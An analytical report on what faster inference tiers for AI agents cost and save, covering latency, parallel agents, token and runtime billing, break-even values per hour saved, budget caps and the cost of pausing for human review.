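| Automated machine-learning research | *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* | At most 10% | Experiments 90% | 1.1× |

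### Shortening the rest of the run

As models get faster, developers gain more from removing other delays. OpenAI saw this when it prepared Codex-Spark. Its earlier flagship models wrote about 65 tokens per second, slowly enough to hide the time its servers spent checking and processing each request (Yu and Nathan, 2026, *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*). When the model wrote almost 1,000 tokens per second, users noticed that delay.

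If this processing takes half a second per call, it accounts for 15% of the call's time at the old speed, when writing 184 tokens takes 2.8 seconds. At 1,000 tokens per second, writing them takes 0.18 seconds, and the processing accounts for 73% of the time.

OpenAI first cut the time to first token by close to 45%, partly by removing network steps and speeding up its safety checks. It then added a persistent connection, so the servers can keep the earlier conversation in memory and Codex sends only what is new. Some safety checks also process only the new text, and billing for one call overlaps with the next call.

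Yu and Nathan say that these changes made agent loops 40% faster. Dawkins and Zheng (2026) write in *WebSocket support for OpenAI Responses API live on AI Gateway* that OpenAI's figure is a maximum for runs with at least 20 tool calls. The average request in *TraceLab* has about 11 tool calls and the median has two, so most requests would probably gain less.

Agents can also run several tools at once. If an agent needs three unrelated files, the harness can open them together and make one trip back to the model instead of three. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called LLM-Compiler that works out which calls depend on each other and runs the rest in parallel. Coding agents rarely do this yet, averaging only 1.2 tool calls per step in *TraceLab*. Some calls must still run in order, since an agent can't test a change before making it.

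*Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) describes a method that starts likely tool calls before the model issues them. If the guess is right, the result is ready sooner. This works best for actions that are easy to discard, such as a search, and is risky for actions like sending an email. Reusing earlier results also saves time. In one search service studied in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, repeated queries made up two-thirds of search calls. A cache for tool results cut total search time by 19.3%.

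Removing a delay doesn't always make an agent faster, because it can cause extra waits and steps that cancel the time saved. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the time between an action and the next screenshot from seconds to at most 28 milliseconds. GPT-6 Astra then sometimes received a screenshot before the program had responded. In one case, the "Save As" window it had opened wasn't visible yet, so it had to request a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

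An agent can save more time by taking fewer steps than by taking each step faster. In the same study, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort and 268 at medium, although it wrote more than twice as many tokens at medium. With more reasoning, it needed about 33 steps instead of 56 because it repeated fewer failed actions. A speed tier would have helped little at low effort, because the model wrote only about 1,600 tokens per task, which takes 32 seconds at 50 tokens per second. More reasoning doesn't always save time. On the same benchmark, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash took about twice as long at medium effort as at low and scored no higher.

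In a more extreme case, Yuan and colleagues found that one model, when run without reasoning, failed on 95% of its attempts to edit files in a set of data tasks. It averaged 109 turns per task, compared with 18 when it reasoned. Faster output would have sped up the failed edits without making them succeed.

### Several agents at once

A user with many separate tasks can get more done with several standard-speed agents than with one fast agent. InfoQ cites OpenAI as saying that a typical engineer on its Codex team runs four to eight agents in parallel. If each task takes a standard agent 100 minutes, as in the Cerebras example, four standard agents finish four tasks in that time, while one agent in a 2.5-times mode finishes about two. One Ultrafast agent at 14 times the output speed would finish 5.6, which is within the four to eight that the engineer's standard agents would finish.

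Parallel agents can deliver a single answer sooner only if the task can be divided. Amdahl's law applies here too. If four agents can share 70% of a task evenly and one agent must do the rest, the task finishes 2.1 times as fast, the same gain as the 2.5-times mode in the Cerebras example. *DynAMO* (2026) studied this kind of division in an industrial workflow where models and coordination took about 91% of the time. Running agents in parallel shortened the workflow because they reasoned at the same time, although each did as much reasoning as before.

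Agents that share a computer can also slow each other down. Choi and colleagues started a coding task every two seconds on one machine and replayed the model's recorded answers at different speeds. With eight processor cores for the tools, cutting the model's response time to a third made the tasks 2.6 times as fast. With two cores, it made them only 1.5 times as fast, because faster answers led more of the agents' tools to run at once and compete for the processor. Amdahl's law applies when the rest of the run takes as long as before, but here it took longer. A team that buys a faster tier for many agents may also need more computing power for their tools.

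Running several agents also divides the user's attention. Er recommends Ultrafast for problems that deserve a person's full attention and standard speed for routine tasks that can run in parallel. Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the Cerebras announcement, says tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before he can switch to something else. For users like him, a faster agent may save more working time than the reduction in run time alone, because they don't have to remember where they were after each wait.

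### An earlier finish or another attempt

Users sometimes use the saved time to do more work instead of finishing earlier. OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast is beginning to let them go through several rounds in a working day. OpenAI gives no figures for how many extra rounds its researchers run or how much better their results are.

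Fast inference can make a research agent finish much sooner only if its experiments are short or consist largely of calls to the model. For the automated research agent in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, experiments took 90% of the time. At that share, a ten-hour overnight run would still take nine hours even if the model responded instantly.

Using a faster agent's extra speed to make more attempts can be more useful than getting one result earlier. Suppose an agent needs an hour for a task and succeeds half the time. At 2.1 times the speed, it can make two attempts in about 57 minutes. If the attempts failed independently, the chance of at least one success would rise to 75%. The real gain is probably smaller, because an agent that misunderstood the task once may well do so again.

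Two agents at standard speed could make the same two attempts side by side in an hour, without the higher price per token. A faster agent therefore helps most when the tools respond quickly and each attempt builds on the last, for example when a failed test shows what to change.

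## What a task costs when the agent runs faster

A fast mode raises the price of every token by the same multiple, so a mode that doubles the token price also doubles the cost of a run, however much time it saves. An extra $6 might save half an hour if the model spends most of an hour writing, but less if the agent mostly waits for other software, so customers need to know the cost per hour saved.

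### The bill for one run

In a hypothetical one-hour run on Claude Opus 5.5, the agent makes 67 model calls and writes 160,000 tokens, including its reasoning and tool calls. At 50 tokens per second, the writing takes about 53 minutes of the hour, close to the 88.5% share that the Cerebras test implied. The user's instructions and the tool results add 80,000 tokens, so the conversation grows to 240,000. Each call reuses about 120,000 cached tokens on average, or about 8 million over the run.

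| Tokens | Number | Standard price per million | Standard cost | Fast mode cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input, stored in the cache | 240,000 | $5.00 | $1.20 | $2.40 |
| Input read from the cache | 8,000,000 | $0.20 | $1.60 | $3.20 |
| Output | 160,000 | $20.00 | $3.20 | $6.40 |
| Total | | | $6.00 | $12.00 |

The customer pays for most of the model's writing twice, first as output and then as new input when the next call adds it to the cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the charges for storing and reading cached tokens as multiples of the input price. Those multiples apply to the fast price, so every charge on the bill doubles. Input accounts for $2.80 of the extra $6, although fast mode speeds up only the output.

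Other charges can add to the bill. Anthropic adds 10% to all token prices if the customer requires processing in the United States, which brings the fast run to $13.20. OpenAI charges more for long prompts on some models. For GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode, a long prompt raises the input price from $8 to $16 and the output price from $40 to $60. Anthropic's fee for web searches is $10 per thousand at either speed.

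The invented run is larger than most. Its tokens would use 72 credits, while OpenAI's *Codex rate card* estimates that a typical Codex task on GPT-6.1 Sol uses 2 to 15. A credit costs four cents, according to *When your Codex allowance runs out, use an API key* (2026) by WorkOS, a software company that tested several ways of paying for Codex. At that price, a typical task costs 8 to 60 cents at standard speed, 16 cents to $1.20 in fast mode and 48 cents to $3.60 on Ultrafast.

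### What an hour saved costs

The break-even value of an hour is the extra cost of a run divided by the hours it saves. The faster tier is worth buying if finishing an hour sooner is worth more than that to the customer.

At 2.5 times the output speed, the example's 53 minutes of writing shrink to 21 and everything else still takes 7, so the run finishes in 28 minutes. The customer pays $6 more and saves 32 minutes, which makes fast mode worth its price to anyone who values an hour at more than about $11. At Anthropic's original price multiple of six, saving the same 32 minutes would cost $30 more, and the threshold would be about $57 an hour.

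Ultrafast also costs six times the standard price on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but its maximum speed is eight times standard. At that speed, a one-hour run that costs $6 at the standard price, with the same division of time, would finish in under 14 minutes. The customer would pay an extra $30 to save 46 minutes, or about $39 for each hour saved.

A customer who can also buy fast mode should compare Ultrafast with fast mode, not standard speed. Moving from fast mode to Ultrafast costs another $24 and saves less than 15 minutes, or about $99 for each hour saved. For someone who values an hour at $60, Ultrafast is better than standard speed, but fast mode is better than both. Compared with standard speed, fast mode saves 32 minutes, worth $32 to this customer, for an extra $6, while Ultrafast saves 46 minutes, worth $46, for an extra $30.

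| Price and output speed | Compared with | Extra cost | Time saved | Break-even value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× price, 2.5× speed | Standard | $6 | 32 minutes | $11 |
| 6× price, 2.5× speed | Standard | $30 | 32 minutes | $57 |
| 6× price, 8× speed | Standard | $30 | 46 minutes | $39 |
| 6× price, 8× speed | Fast mode at 2× | $24 | 15 minutes | $99 |
| 3× price, 8× speed | Standard | $12 | 46 minutes | $16 |
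| 3× price, 8× speed | Fast mode at 2× | $6 | 15 minutes | $25 |

The last two rows use OpenAI's introductory price multiple for the GPT-6.2 models, assuming Ultrafast also runs them at eight times standard speed. If it does, Ultrafast would be worth buying until the end of February for many people who would be better off going back to fast mode in March.

These thresholds rise and fall with the cost of the run. At the February prices in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, the same tokens would have cost $9.50 at standard speed on Claude Opus 4.6 and $57 in fast mode, where reading a million cached tokens cost $3. Paying the extra $47.50 to save 32 minutes comes to about $89 per hour saved, eight times the current figure for Opus 5.5.

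### Why the threshold depends on the mix of tokens

Waiting for tools does not change the break-even value by itself. If the example run also included a two-hour test suite, fast mode would still cost $6 more and save 32 minutes. The share of the bill spent on output matters more, because the customer pays double for every token but only the output is generated faster.

At 50 tokens per second, Opus 5.5 writes $3.60 worth of output in an hour. If output made up the whole bill, fast mode at 2.5 times the speed would break even when an hour saved is worth $6. If output is a smaller share of the bill, the break-even value is $6 divided by that share. Output is 53% of the bill in the example, so an hour saved must be worth about $11.

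Anthropic's price page includes a sample one-hour coding session that uses 10,000 new input tokens, 40,000 cached ones and 15,000 output tokens. The tokens cost about 35 cents, and output makes up 86% of that. Fast mode would save only three minutes, and it would break even if that time were worth about $7 an hour.

The calls in *TraceLab* have much longer histories and shorter outputs than those of the customer in the example. At Opus 5.5's prices, output is about 13% of the cost of a call with the median token counts, and the threshold rises to about $45. Developers with long conversations and short outputs therefore pay about four times as much for each saved hour as that customer does. Starting a new conversation for a new task lowers the threshold, because the model rereads less history on each call.

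In August 2026, WorkOS ran a long programming task on GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API, four times at standard speed and four times with the priority setting, which now selects fast mode. The median run took 1,544 seconds at standard speed and 1,052 seconds with priority. WorkOS calculated from its token counts and the list prices that a run cost $10.73 at standard speed and $20.36 with priority. The extra $9.63 saved about eight minutes, or roughly $70 per hour saved.

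This is so far above $11 for two reasons. First, most of the premium went on input, since output accounted for only about $1.80 of the standard run's cost at the list price of $30 per million tokens. Second, the run became only 1.47 times as fast. If output really was 2.5 times as fast, the model spent just over half of the original time writing. The $70 is a rough figure because it comes from four runs per setting on one type of task, and WorkOS did not check its calculated costs against an invoice.

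The same tests show that a customer should check the standard speed of other services before paying for a faster tier. Codex users who had exhausted their plan could buy credits or use an API key, at the same price per token. With credits, the median run took 2,230 seconds at standard speed. Fast mode cut that to 1,569 seconds, at a calculated cost of $29.84. The API at standard speed delivered the same result in about the same time for about a third of the price. WorkOS tested one account in one region over five days. OpenAI has since lowered the credit multiple for fast mode from 2.5 to 2, so the price gap may now be smaller.

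### Changing speed during a conversation

The figures above assume that the user chooses fast mode at the start. Turning it on later costs more, because the two speeds have separate caches and the user pays the full fast input price for the whole conversation on the first fast request. For API customers, only the descriptions of the agent's tools stay in the cache, according to Anthropic's caching documentation.

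Halfway through the example run, the conversation contains about 120,000 tokens. Reading them from the fast cache would cost $0.05. Processing them again costs $0.96, or $1.20 including the charge for storing them for later calls. That is a fifth of the cost of the whole run at standard speed.

The late switch also leaves less time to save. The second half of the run costs $3.40 at standard speed, more than the first half, because the model rereads a longer conversation on each call. Fast mode adds another $3.40, plus about $1.15 for the switch, and saves 16 minutes. The user pays about $17 per hour saved, compared with $11 when choosing fast mode at the start.

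Switching back and forth can cost still more. A user who returns to standard speed within a few minutes may still have the older part of the conversation in the standard cache and pay only for the rest. After a longer gap, the cache has expired and the user pays to store the whole conversation again. Anthropic treats Claude Code's automatic switches the same way. Suppose a session starts in fast mode and reaches its rate limit at 200,000 tokens. Storing the conversation in the standard cache costs $1. If the session returns to fast mode after the fast-mode cache has expired, storing the conversation there again costs $2. The two switches cost $3 in total, half of what the example run costs at standard speed.

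If a user switches to fast mode while the agent is working, Claude Code accepts the command but finishes the current turn at the original speed.

Users have cheaper ways to speed up a conversation that is already long. On Opus 5.5, a user with an API key or a Claude subscription can lower the effort setting without losing the cache. Users can also have Claude Code replace the conversation with a summary before they turn on fast mode. If the standard cache is still valid, the input for the summary costs little, and the fast request then has far less to process. The agent loses any details that the summary leaves out.

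### Spend rate and budget caps

A faster agent costs more per token and uses more tokens per hour, so its cost per hour of clock time is the standard hourly cost multiplied by both the price ratio and the end-to-end speed-up. In the example, fast mode doubles the price per token and makes the run 2.1 times as fast, which raises the cost from $6 to about $26 an hour. At six times the price and eight times the output speed, the run is 4.4 times as fast and costs about $159 an hour.

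| | Standard | 2× price, 2.5× speed | 6× price, 8× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | $6 | $12 | $36 |
| Time to finish | 60 minutes | 28 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Spend rate | $6 an hour | $26 an hour | $159 an hour |
| Time to spend $50 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Cost if the agent runs for 8 hours | $48 | $205 | $1,275 |

An agent that completes its task stops spending at $12 or $36, so its spend rate matters little. The rate matters much more when an agent gets stuck in a loop, for example repeating a failed edit or running the same broken command, because it keeps spending until someone notices. If the owner checks after half an hour, the agent will have wasted $3 at standard speed, $13 in fast mode or $80 on the fastest tier.

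An agent stuck in a loop can spend money even faster, because failed commands tend to return quickly and the model may be generating tokens nearly all the time. As generation approaches 100% of the run time, the spend rate approaches 5 times the standard rate in fast mode and 48 times on the faster tier. A more expensive model also raises the standard rate. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the tokens in the example cost $19 at standard speed and $114 on Ultrafast. If the Ultrafast run takes the same 14 minutes, that is about $500 an hour.

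A time limit is therefore a poor way to control spending on a faster tier. A one-hour limit holds the example agent to $6 at standard speed but allows $159 on the fastest tier. A cap in dollars or tokens still works, but people have less time to react before a faster agent reaches it. With an alert at $40 and a cap at $50, a team has 100 minutes to respond at standard speed, 23 minutes in fast mode and less than 4 on the fastest tier. The cap needs to stop the agent automatically, because a person may not read the alert in time.

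Spending can also exceed a cap. WorkOS notes that a Codex credit balance can fall below zero if other tasks use up the remaining credit after a task starts. This is more likely when several fast agents share a balance, since each spends more before the balance is updated. Charges for using Claude through Microsoft's cloud arrive in hourly batches, so a fast agent could spend $26 before any of it appears on the bill.

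A subscriber's balance of usage credits limits what fast mode can cost in Claude Code, but the agent keeps working after the credits run out. According to Anthropic, Claude Code resends each rejected request at standard speed and price. An agent in a loop would therefore keep looping, but more slowly. In an automated session, fast mode stays on, and Claude Code reports the lack of credits once per turn.

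Anthropic's console separates fast from standard spending, and OpenAI's usage dashboard groups requests by tier. API customers can use these breakdowns to find projects where someone left a faster tier on by default.

### Who buys speed

Anthropic recommends fast mode mainly for interactive work, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks, batch jobs and the automatic checks that run whenever a developer submits code. OpenAI similarly suggests fast mode for applications that people use directly, and says that large data-processing and asynchronous jobs often don't need the better performance.

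OpenAI's examples for the Ultrafast preview were also mostly cases in which someone is waiting, such as engineers repairing a failed system, analysts following a market and callers speaking to a support agent. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, one of the first customers, said in OpenAI's announcement that the speed let developers work with the models in "a more focused and productive way". His endorsement includes no measurement of time or money saved.

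OpenAI chose the preview customers, so they are weak evidence about demand in general. On its sign-up page, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, OpenAI told applicants that access would depend on available capacity and how well their work suited the tier.

For some of these businesses, the value of time depends on lost sales rather than an employee's hourly cost. OpenAI mentions shoppers who abandon a purchase while they hesitate. On Opus 5.5, fast mode adds about 3 cents to the median *TraceLab* call. A shop that makes $50 of profit per sale recovers that cost if faster answers save one extra sale in about 1,500 calls. A shopping assistant would usually have shorter conversations than a coding agent, so it could need even fewer extra sales to break even.

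Public spending figures don't separate standard use from fast use. OpenAI says Codex costs about $100 to $200 per developer per month on average, depending on the model, the number of agents running at once and the use of fast mode. If all of that were standard use, moving everything to fast mode would add another $100 to $200. An employer that values a developer's hour at $50 would need fast mode to save each developer two to four hours a month to cover the increase. The average probably includes some fast use already, in which case the increase would be smaller.

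For Codex subscribers, fast mode uses the plan's included allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate and Ultrafast at 8 times, compared with 2 and 6 times for purchased credits. An allowance that covers 100 tasks at standard speed covers 40 in fast mode and 12 on Ultrafast. But subscribers who would otherwise have allowance left when it renews lose nothing by using it faster.

This may be why some users want speed for work that the companies recommend running at standard speed. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a Codex user asked for modes at 3, 6 and 12 times standard speed for long autonomous sessions, including audits, log analysis and documentation. The user suggested combining them with a feature that lets subscribers reset their usage. One post doesn't show how many others want this.

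### When nobody is waiting

The companies' advice reflects a reasonable objection to buying speed for a background agent. If an agent finishes at 2 a.m. instead of 3 a.m. and its owner reads the result at 9, the hour saved is worth nothing. The objection also partly applies during the day. If a developer does other useful work for three-quarters of the time an agent is running, fast mode saves the developer only 15 minutes for each hour it cuts from the run, and the break-even value in the example rises from $11 to about $45.

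However, other work may depend on the agent even when nobody is watching it. OpenAI's researchers, for example, gain from an earlier result if it lets them start another round of experiments the same day. If three developers are held up waiting for a bug fix, finishing it sooner saves time for all three.

Other agents may also be waiting for the agent to finish. *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for Codex users, rates Ultrafast as highly valuable for tasks that coordinate several subagents, because delays add up from one step to the next. Vaughan made this judgment about how such tasks work before Codex offered Ultrafast, and does not support it with timings.

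When agents work in parallel, the time fast mode saves depends on which agent the others are waiting for. Suppose three agents take 60, 40 and 30 minutes, and a fourth needs all three results. If the customer pays $6 to cut the first agent's time to 28 minutes with fast mode, that agent finishes 32 minutes sooner, but the fourth starts only 20 minutes sooner because it must still wait 40 minutes for the second. The customer therefore pays $18 per hour saved. Speeding up only the 30-minute agent would save no time, because the fourth would still wait an hour for the first.

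## Charging for agents by the hour

A faster agent finishes sooner, which saves the customer money wherever the seller charges for time. Some companies charge for tokens plus an hourly fee for the machine the agent works on. Others charge an hourly price that covers the model too, or rent out model capacity that the customer pays for whether or not they use it. At most current machine rates, fast mode saves a few cents of runtime for every few dollars it adds in tokens.

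### What starts and stops the clock

Claude Managed Agents runs a customer's agent on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour a session is running, on top of the usual token prices, and measures the time to the millisecond. It doesn't charge for time the session spends waiting for the user's next message or for permission to use a tool. Time spent running a test suite inside the session is probably billed, because Anthropic doesn't list running tools among the exemptions. Alibaba Cloud introduced a similar fee in August 2026, at CNY 0.5 (about 7 US cents) per running hour.

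OpenAI rents out containers in which its models run code. Prices range from $0.03 per 20 minutes for 1 GB of memory to $1.92 per 20 minutes for 64 GB, or $0.09 to $5.76 an hour. OpenAI bills eligible sessions by the minute, with a five-minute minimum. It lists no exemption for waiting, so an open container presumably costs the same while it runs code, while the model writes and while a person decides what to do next.

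Amazon Web Services (AWS) charges separately for processor time and memory on AgentCore, its service for hosting agents. A virtual processor core costs $0.1276 an hour and a gigabyte of memory $0.0169, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*. The processor charge falls to zero while the agent waits for a model, an outside tool or a person, as long as nothing else is running. The memory charge continues, but the newest version of the service releases idle memory after 120 seconds. In one of AWS's examples, a customer support agent spends nine minutes of a ten-minute session waiting. The session costs two-thirds of a cent, and memory accounts for 68% of that.

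AWS also rents out whole servers for agents that need more memory or work for days at a time. The customer pays the server's normal price plus a 12% fee from when the server boots until it stops, including time the agent spends waiting.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bills large companies in agent compute units (ACUs). These mostly measure the number and complexity of Devin's actions rather than time. Cognition says that time on the virtual machine is typically a small fraction of the total. Devin uses almost no ACUs while it waits for a reply or a test suite, and after five idle minutes it normally goes to sleep and uses none.

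AWS sells two specialized agents at an hourly price that includes use of the model. One of them, DevOps Agent, investigates failures in a company's computer systems. It costs $0.0083 per second, or about $30 an hour, according to AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post. AWS charges only for the time the agent spends working.

The other agent, which AWS (2026) released in March, attacks a customer's web application to find security holes. AWS charges $50 per task-hour. AWS's *Pricing and billing* defines task-hours as the time the agent spends "reasoning and acting". AWS adds up the time of tasks that run in parallel, so five two-hour tasks run at once cost $500, although the customer waits only two hours.

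| Service | Rate | Charge while a tool runs | Charge while a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | $0.08 per session-hour, plus tokens | Probably | None |
| OpenAI containers | $0.09 to $5.76 an hour, plus tokens | Yes | Yes, while the container stays open |
| AgentCore, shared machines | By processor and memory use, plus tokens | Memory, and any processor time the tool uses | Memory, until AWS releases it |
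| AgentCore, whole servers | Server price plus 12%, plus tokens | Yes | Yes, until the server stops |
| Devin, enterprise | ACUs, at a negotiated price | Almost none for a test suite | Almost none, then none once asleep |
| AWS DevOps Agent | About $30 an hour, model included | Unclear | None |
| AWS penetration testing | $50 per task-hour, model included | Unclear | None |

### Whether speed pays for itself

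When a customer pays for both tokens and runtime,

cost of a run = price multiple × token cost + hourly rate × standard run time ÷ end-to-end speed-up.

Anthropic lets customers turn on fast mode in a managed agent's settings. The one-hour example run on Claude Opus 5.5 used $6 of tokens, and fast mode cut it to 28 minutes, a speed-up of 2.14. At standard speed, the run would cost $6 for tokens and $0.08 for runtime, or $6.08 in total. In fast mode, it would cost $12 for tokens and about $0.04 for runtime ($0.08 ÷ 2.14), or $12.04 in total.

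An hourly runtime charge adds to the cost of waiting, so fast mode pays for itself when that charge exceeds the break-even value of an hour, about $11 in this example. Anthropic's fee of 8 cents an hour would have to be about 140 times as high to reach that level.

Faster inference can save little even when runtime is a large share of the bill. In Anthropic's sample one-hour session, runtime accounts for 8 cents of the 43-cent bill, or 19%. Fast mode would shorten that session by only three minutes, saving 0.4 cents of runtime but adding 35 cents to the token cost.

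The table compares the two amounts for the one-hour example run. The run's tokens cost $3 at GPT-6.1 Sol's standard-speed prices, half as much as on Opus 5.5. The last row uses the $2 an hour that Erdil assumed for renting an H100 chip.

| Machine | Hourly rate | Model | Runtime saved by fast mode | Extra token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents session | $0.08 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.04 | $6 |
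| AWS server with 8 cores and 16 GB | $0.32 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.17 | $6 |
| OpenAI container, 1 GB | $0.09 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.05 | $3 |
| OpenAI container, 64 GB | $5.76 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $3.07 | $3 |
| Server with eight H100 chips | $16 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8.53 | $6 |

OpenAI's largest container is expensive enough for fast mode to break even, but only if OpenAI bills by the minute. If it charges in 20-minute blocks, fast mode cuts the run from three blocks to two and saves only $1.92. Ultrafast, at six times the standard price, would save at most $4.48 in container charges and add $15 to the token cost.

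The case for fast mode is clearest with the server that has eight H100s. An agent running machine-learning experiments may hold such a server while the model plans the next experiment, and fast mode then lowers the total bill even if nobody is waiting for the result.

Customers on AgentCore's shared machines have even less reason to buy speed than the hourly rates suggest. They already pay nothing for the processor while the model writes, so faster writing reduces only the memory charge. Holding 4 GB of memory for an hour costs less than 7 cents, and fast mode would save at most half of that.

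### Reserved capacity

Companies with steady traffic can pay for a model's capacity by the hour instead of by the token. Microsoft sells this capacity in provisioned throughput units and charges for them whether or not they are handling requests. A customer can't pause a deployment and must delete it to stop the charge. Deleting it every evening is risky, because Microsoft doesn't guarantee that the same capacity will be available the next morning.

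Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises on software contracts, puts the price of a unit at $1.00 an hour, $260 a month or $2,652 a year. The monthly price is lower for anyone who keeps a unit for more than 260 hours, or about 11 days. A deployment of 300 units, the size Microsoft uses as an example, costs $300 an hour at the hourly price. If the agents using it all stop for 16 hours overnight, the company spends $4,800 on idle capacity.

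Finishing early doesn't lower this bill, so a faster agent saves the company money only if other work fills the spare time or the company can manage with fewer units.

OpenAI measures reserved capacity in dollars per minute, according to its *Reserved Tier for API Customers*. A customer who reserves $2 a minute can use up to $2 worth of tokens at list prices each minute, and pays the normal price for anything above that. The reservation covers both standard and fast-mode requests. If a typical run costs $6 at standard speed and $12 in fast mode, the reservation covers 20 standard runs an hour or 10 fast ones. Because OpenAI counts each minute separately, an agent in fast mode that uses tokens in short bursts can exceed the reservation in one minute and leave much of it unused in the next.

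### Who gains when the agent gets faster

An hourly price that includes the model gives the seller a reason not to speed up the agent. AWS earns $3.98 from an eight-minute investigation by DevOps Agent. If AWS made the agent 2.1 times as fast at the same hourly price, it would earn $1.90 from the same investigation. To keep earning $3.98, it would have to raise the price from about $30 an hour to about $63.

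Even that would only keep revenue the same. If the faster model added $1 to AWS's costs for each investigation, AWS would need to charge about $78 an hour to make the same profit. The customer would then pay $4.98 for an investigation that takes under four minutes. That may be a good deal, but the advertised hourly price would have risen by 160%, so sellers might find it easier to keep the slower model.

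Customers have some protection against a slow agent because they can compare the cost of a finished investigation instead of the hourly rate, and they may leave a seller whose rivals are faster. A faster agent could also earn the seller more in total if its lower cost per task led customers to use it more.

Anthropic has no such problem with Managed Agents because the hourly fee is small. When the example run moves to fast mode, Anthropic loses 4 cents in runtime revenue and gains $6 in token revenue.

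If the seller bills only for tokens, its revenue per task is the token cost times the price multiple, however long the task takes. The seller earns nothing extra per task from a faster model at the standard price, so it has a reason to sell speed as a separate tier. It earns more when an agent writes more than it needs to, but not when the agent works slowly. The customer pays for the extra text and for any failed attempts.

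When customers pay per result, the seller bears the cost of tokens and running time. The closest example on AWS's price list is Web Answer, a tool that returns a finished answer with citations. It costs $10 per thousand calls, or one cent per answer, regardless of length. AWS charges for wrong answers too, so the customer still bears the risk of poor quality. Pricing for the penetration-testing agent is partly similar, because AWS repeats the test up to three times without charge after a customer fixes a security hole.

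A seller that earns a fixed amount per result has little reason to buy faster tokens. Suppose a customer pays $20 for a finished task and the seller's only cost is tokens. The seller makes $14 if the run costs $6 at standard speed, and $8 if it costs $12 in fast mode. If the seller could run only one agent at a time and had plenty of work waiting, fast mode would earn more, because $8 every 28 minutes is about $17 an hour, compared with $14 at standard speed. But the seller can usually run a second agent at standard speed and make $28 an hour in total. It would choose fast mode mainly when customers pay more for an earlier result or would otherwise go elsewhere.

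### Changes in 2026

In 2026, several companies changed their prices to more closely match how much computing agents use. OpenAI had charged a flat fee per container, however long it ran. From March 31, it charged that fee for every 20-minute session. The cost of keeping a container open for three hours rose from $0.03 to $0.27 with 1 GB of memory, and from $1.92 to $17.28 with 64 GB. One developer suspected, in the OpenAI community forum thread *Responses API Container Duration Metrics*, that OpenAI had found customers keeping their containers from expiring and wanted to charge for it.

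Container fees could be a large expense even before the change. A developer reported in *Responses API* (2025), another thread on the forum, that these fees made up 55% of one project's bill, and blamed a bug that created new containers unnecessarily.

In April, Cognition moved individuals and smaller teams away from compute units, which had cost $2.00 to $2.25 each according to eesel AI's *Cognition AI pricing explained*. These customers now get an included quota and pay for further use in dollars, according to Cognition's *New self-serve plans for Devin* (2026). Cognition wanted prices that were easier to understand, a lower entry price than the old $500 a month for teams, and charges that reflected the work its products do. It charges more for fast versions of models under this system too.

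Cognition also made its code-review tool run less often by default. Customers who had it check every change now get one review when a proposal first opens, unless they choose otherwise. Cognition said it didn't want the cost of reviews to feel open-ended.

GitHub had similar trouble with fixed subscriptions. The software developer Willison (2026) reported in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* that GitHub tightened usage limits and stopped accepting new individual subscribers in April. GitHub said it did this because long sessions with several agents regularly used far more computing than it had designed the plans to support.

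In August, AWS (2026) let customers cap the task-hours of a penetration test, because security teams had no built-in way to limit the cost. A 20-hour cap limits a test to $1,000. A time limit sets an exact spending limit when the hourly price includes everything, but it controls spending poorly under token billing. If AWS made the agent twice as fast at the same hourly price, the same cap would cover about twice as much testing.

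AWS's new version of AgentCore charges 43% more for processor time and 79% more for memory than the old one, but it releases memory that the agent isn't using, so memory costs less there only if the agent holds it for less than about 56% of the session. An agent that works without a break would be cheaper on the old version, while one that often waits for people could be cheaper on the new one.

### The price of a pause for review

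If billing continues while a person checks an agent's work, the customer pays for the machine as well as the person's time. A half-hour pause costs nothing in a Claude Managed Agents session, but it costs 4.5 cents with OpenAI's smallest container and $2.88 with the largest. The $2.88 is nearly the cost of all the tokens in the GPT-6.1 Sol example.

Speeding up the model makes the pause for review a larger part of the runtime bill. A one-hour run with a half-hour review takes 90 minutes, and the review is a third of that. In fast mode, the total falls to 58 minutes, and the review is more than half. With the largest container, switching to fast mode would save the customer 7 cents overall, while skipping the review would save $2.88. Billing for idle time can therefore encourage customers to cut costs by removing a safeguard.

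Longer reviews cost more if the agent's machine keeps running. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public work, sampled 120 code changes by Devin from July and August 2026. Changes that a person reviewed took a median of 13.4 hours from proposal to acceptance, compared with 19 minutes for the others. In a later sample, which partly covered the same weeks, Amplifying found a median of 1.8 hours for reviewed changes, so neither figure is reliable as a typical wait. Running the AWS server in the table would cost $0.59 for 1.8 hours and $4.35 for 13.4 hours. OpenAI's largest container would cost $10 and $77 for the same periods.

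Sellers can avoid this by pausing the hourly charge. Anthropic stops charging as soon as the session is waiting for a person. Cognition puts Devin to sleep after a delay, which enterprise customers can set to between 5 and 120 minutes. Customers who rent a whole AWS server have to stop it themselves, and they still pay for disk storage while it is stopped.

A review can be expensive even while the hourly charge is paused, if the conversation drops out of the cache. At the end of the Opus 5.5 example, the conversation contains 240,000 tokens. Reading them from the cache costs about 5 cents, but processing and storing them again after a pause of more than five minutes costs $1.20. The $1.15 difference is enough for 14 hours of runtime at Anthropic's rate. Fast mode doubles that difference.

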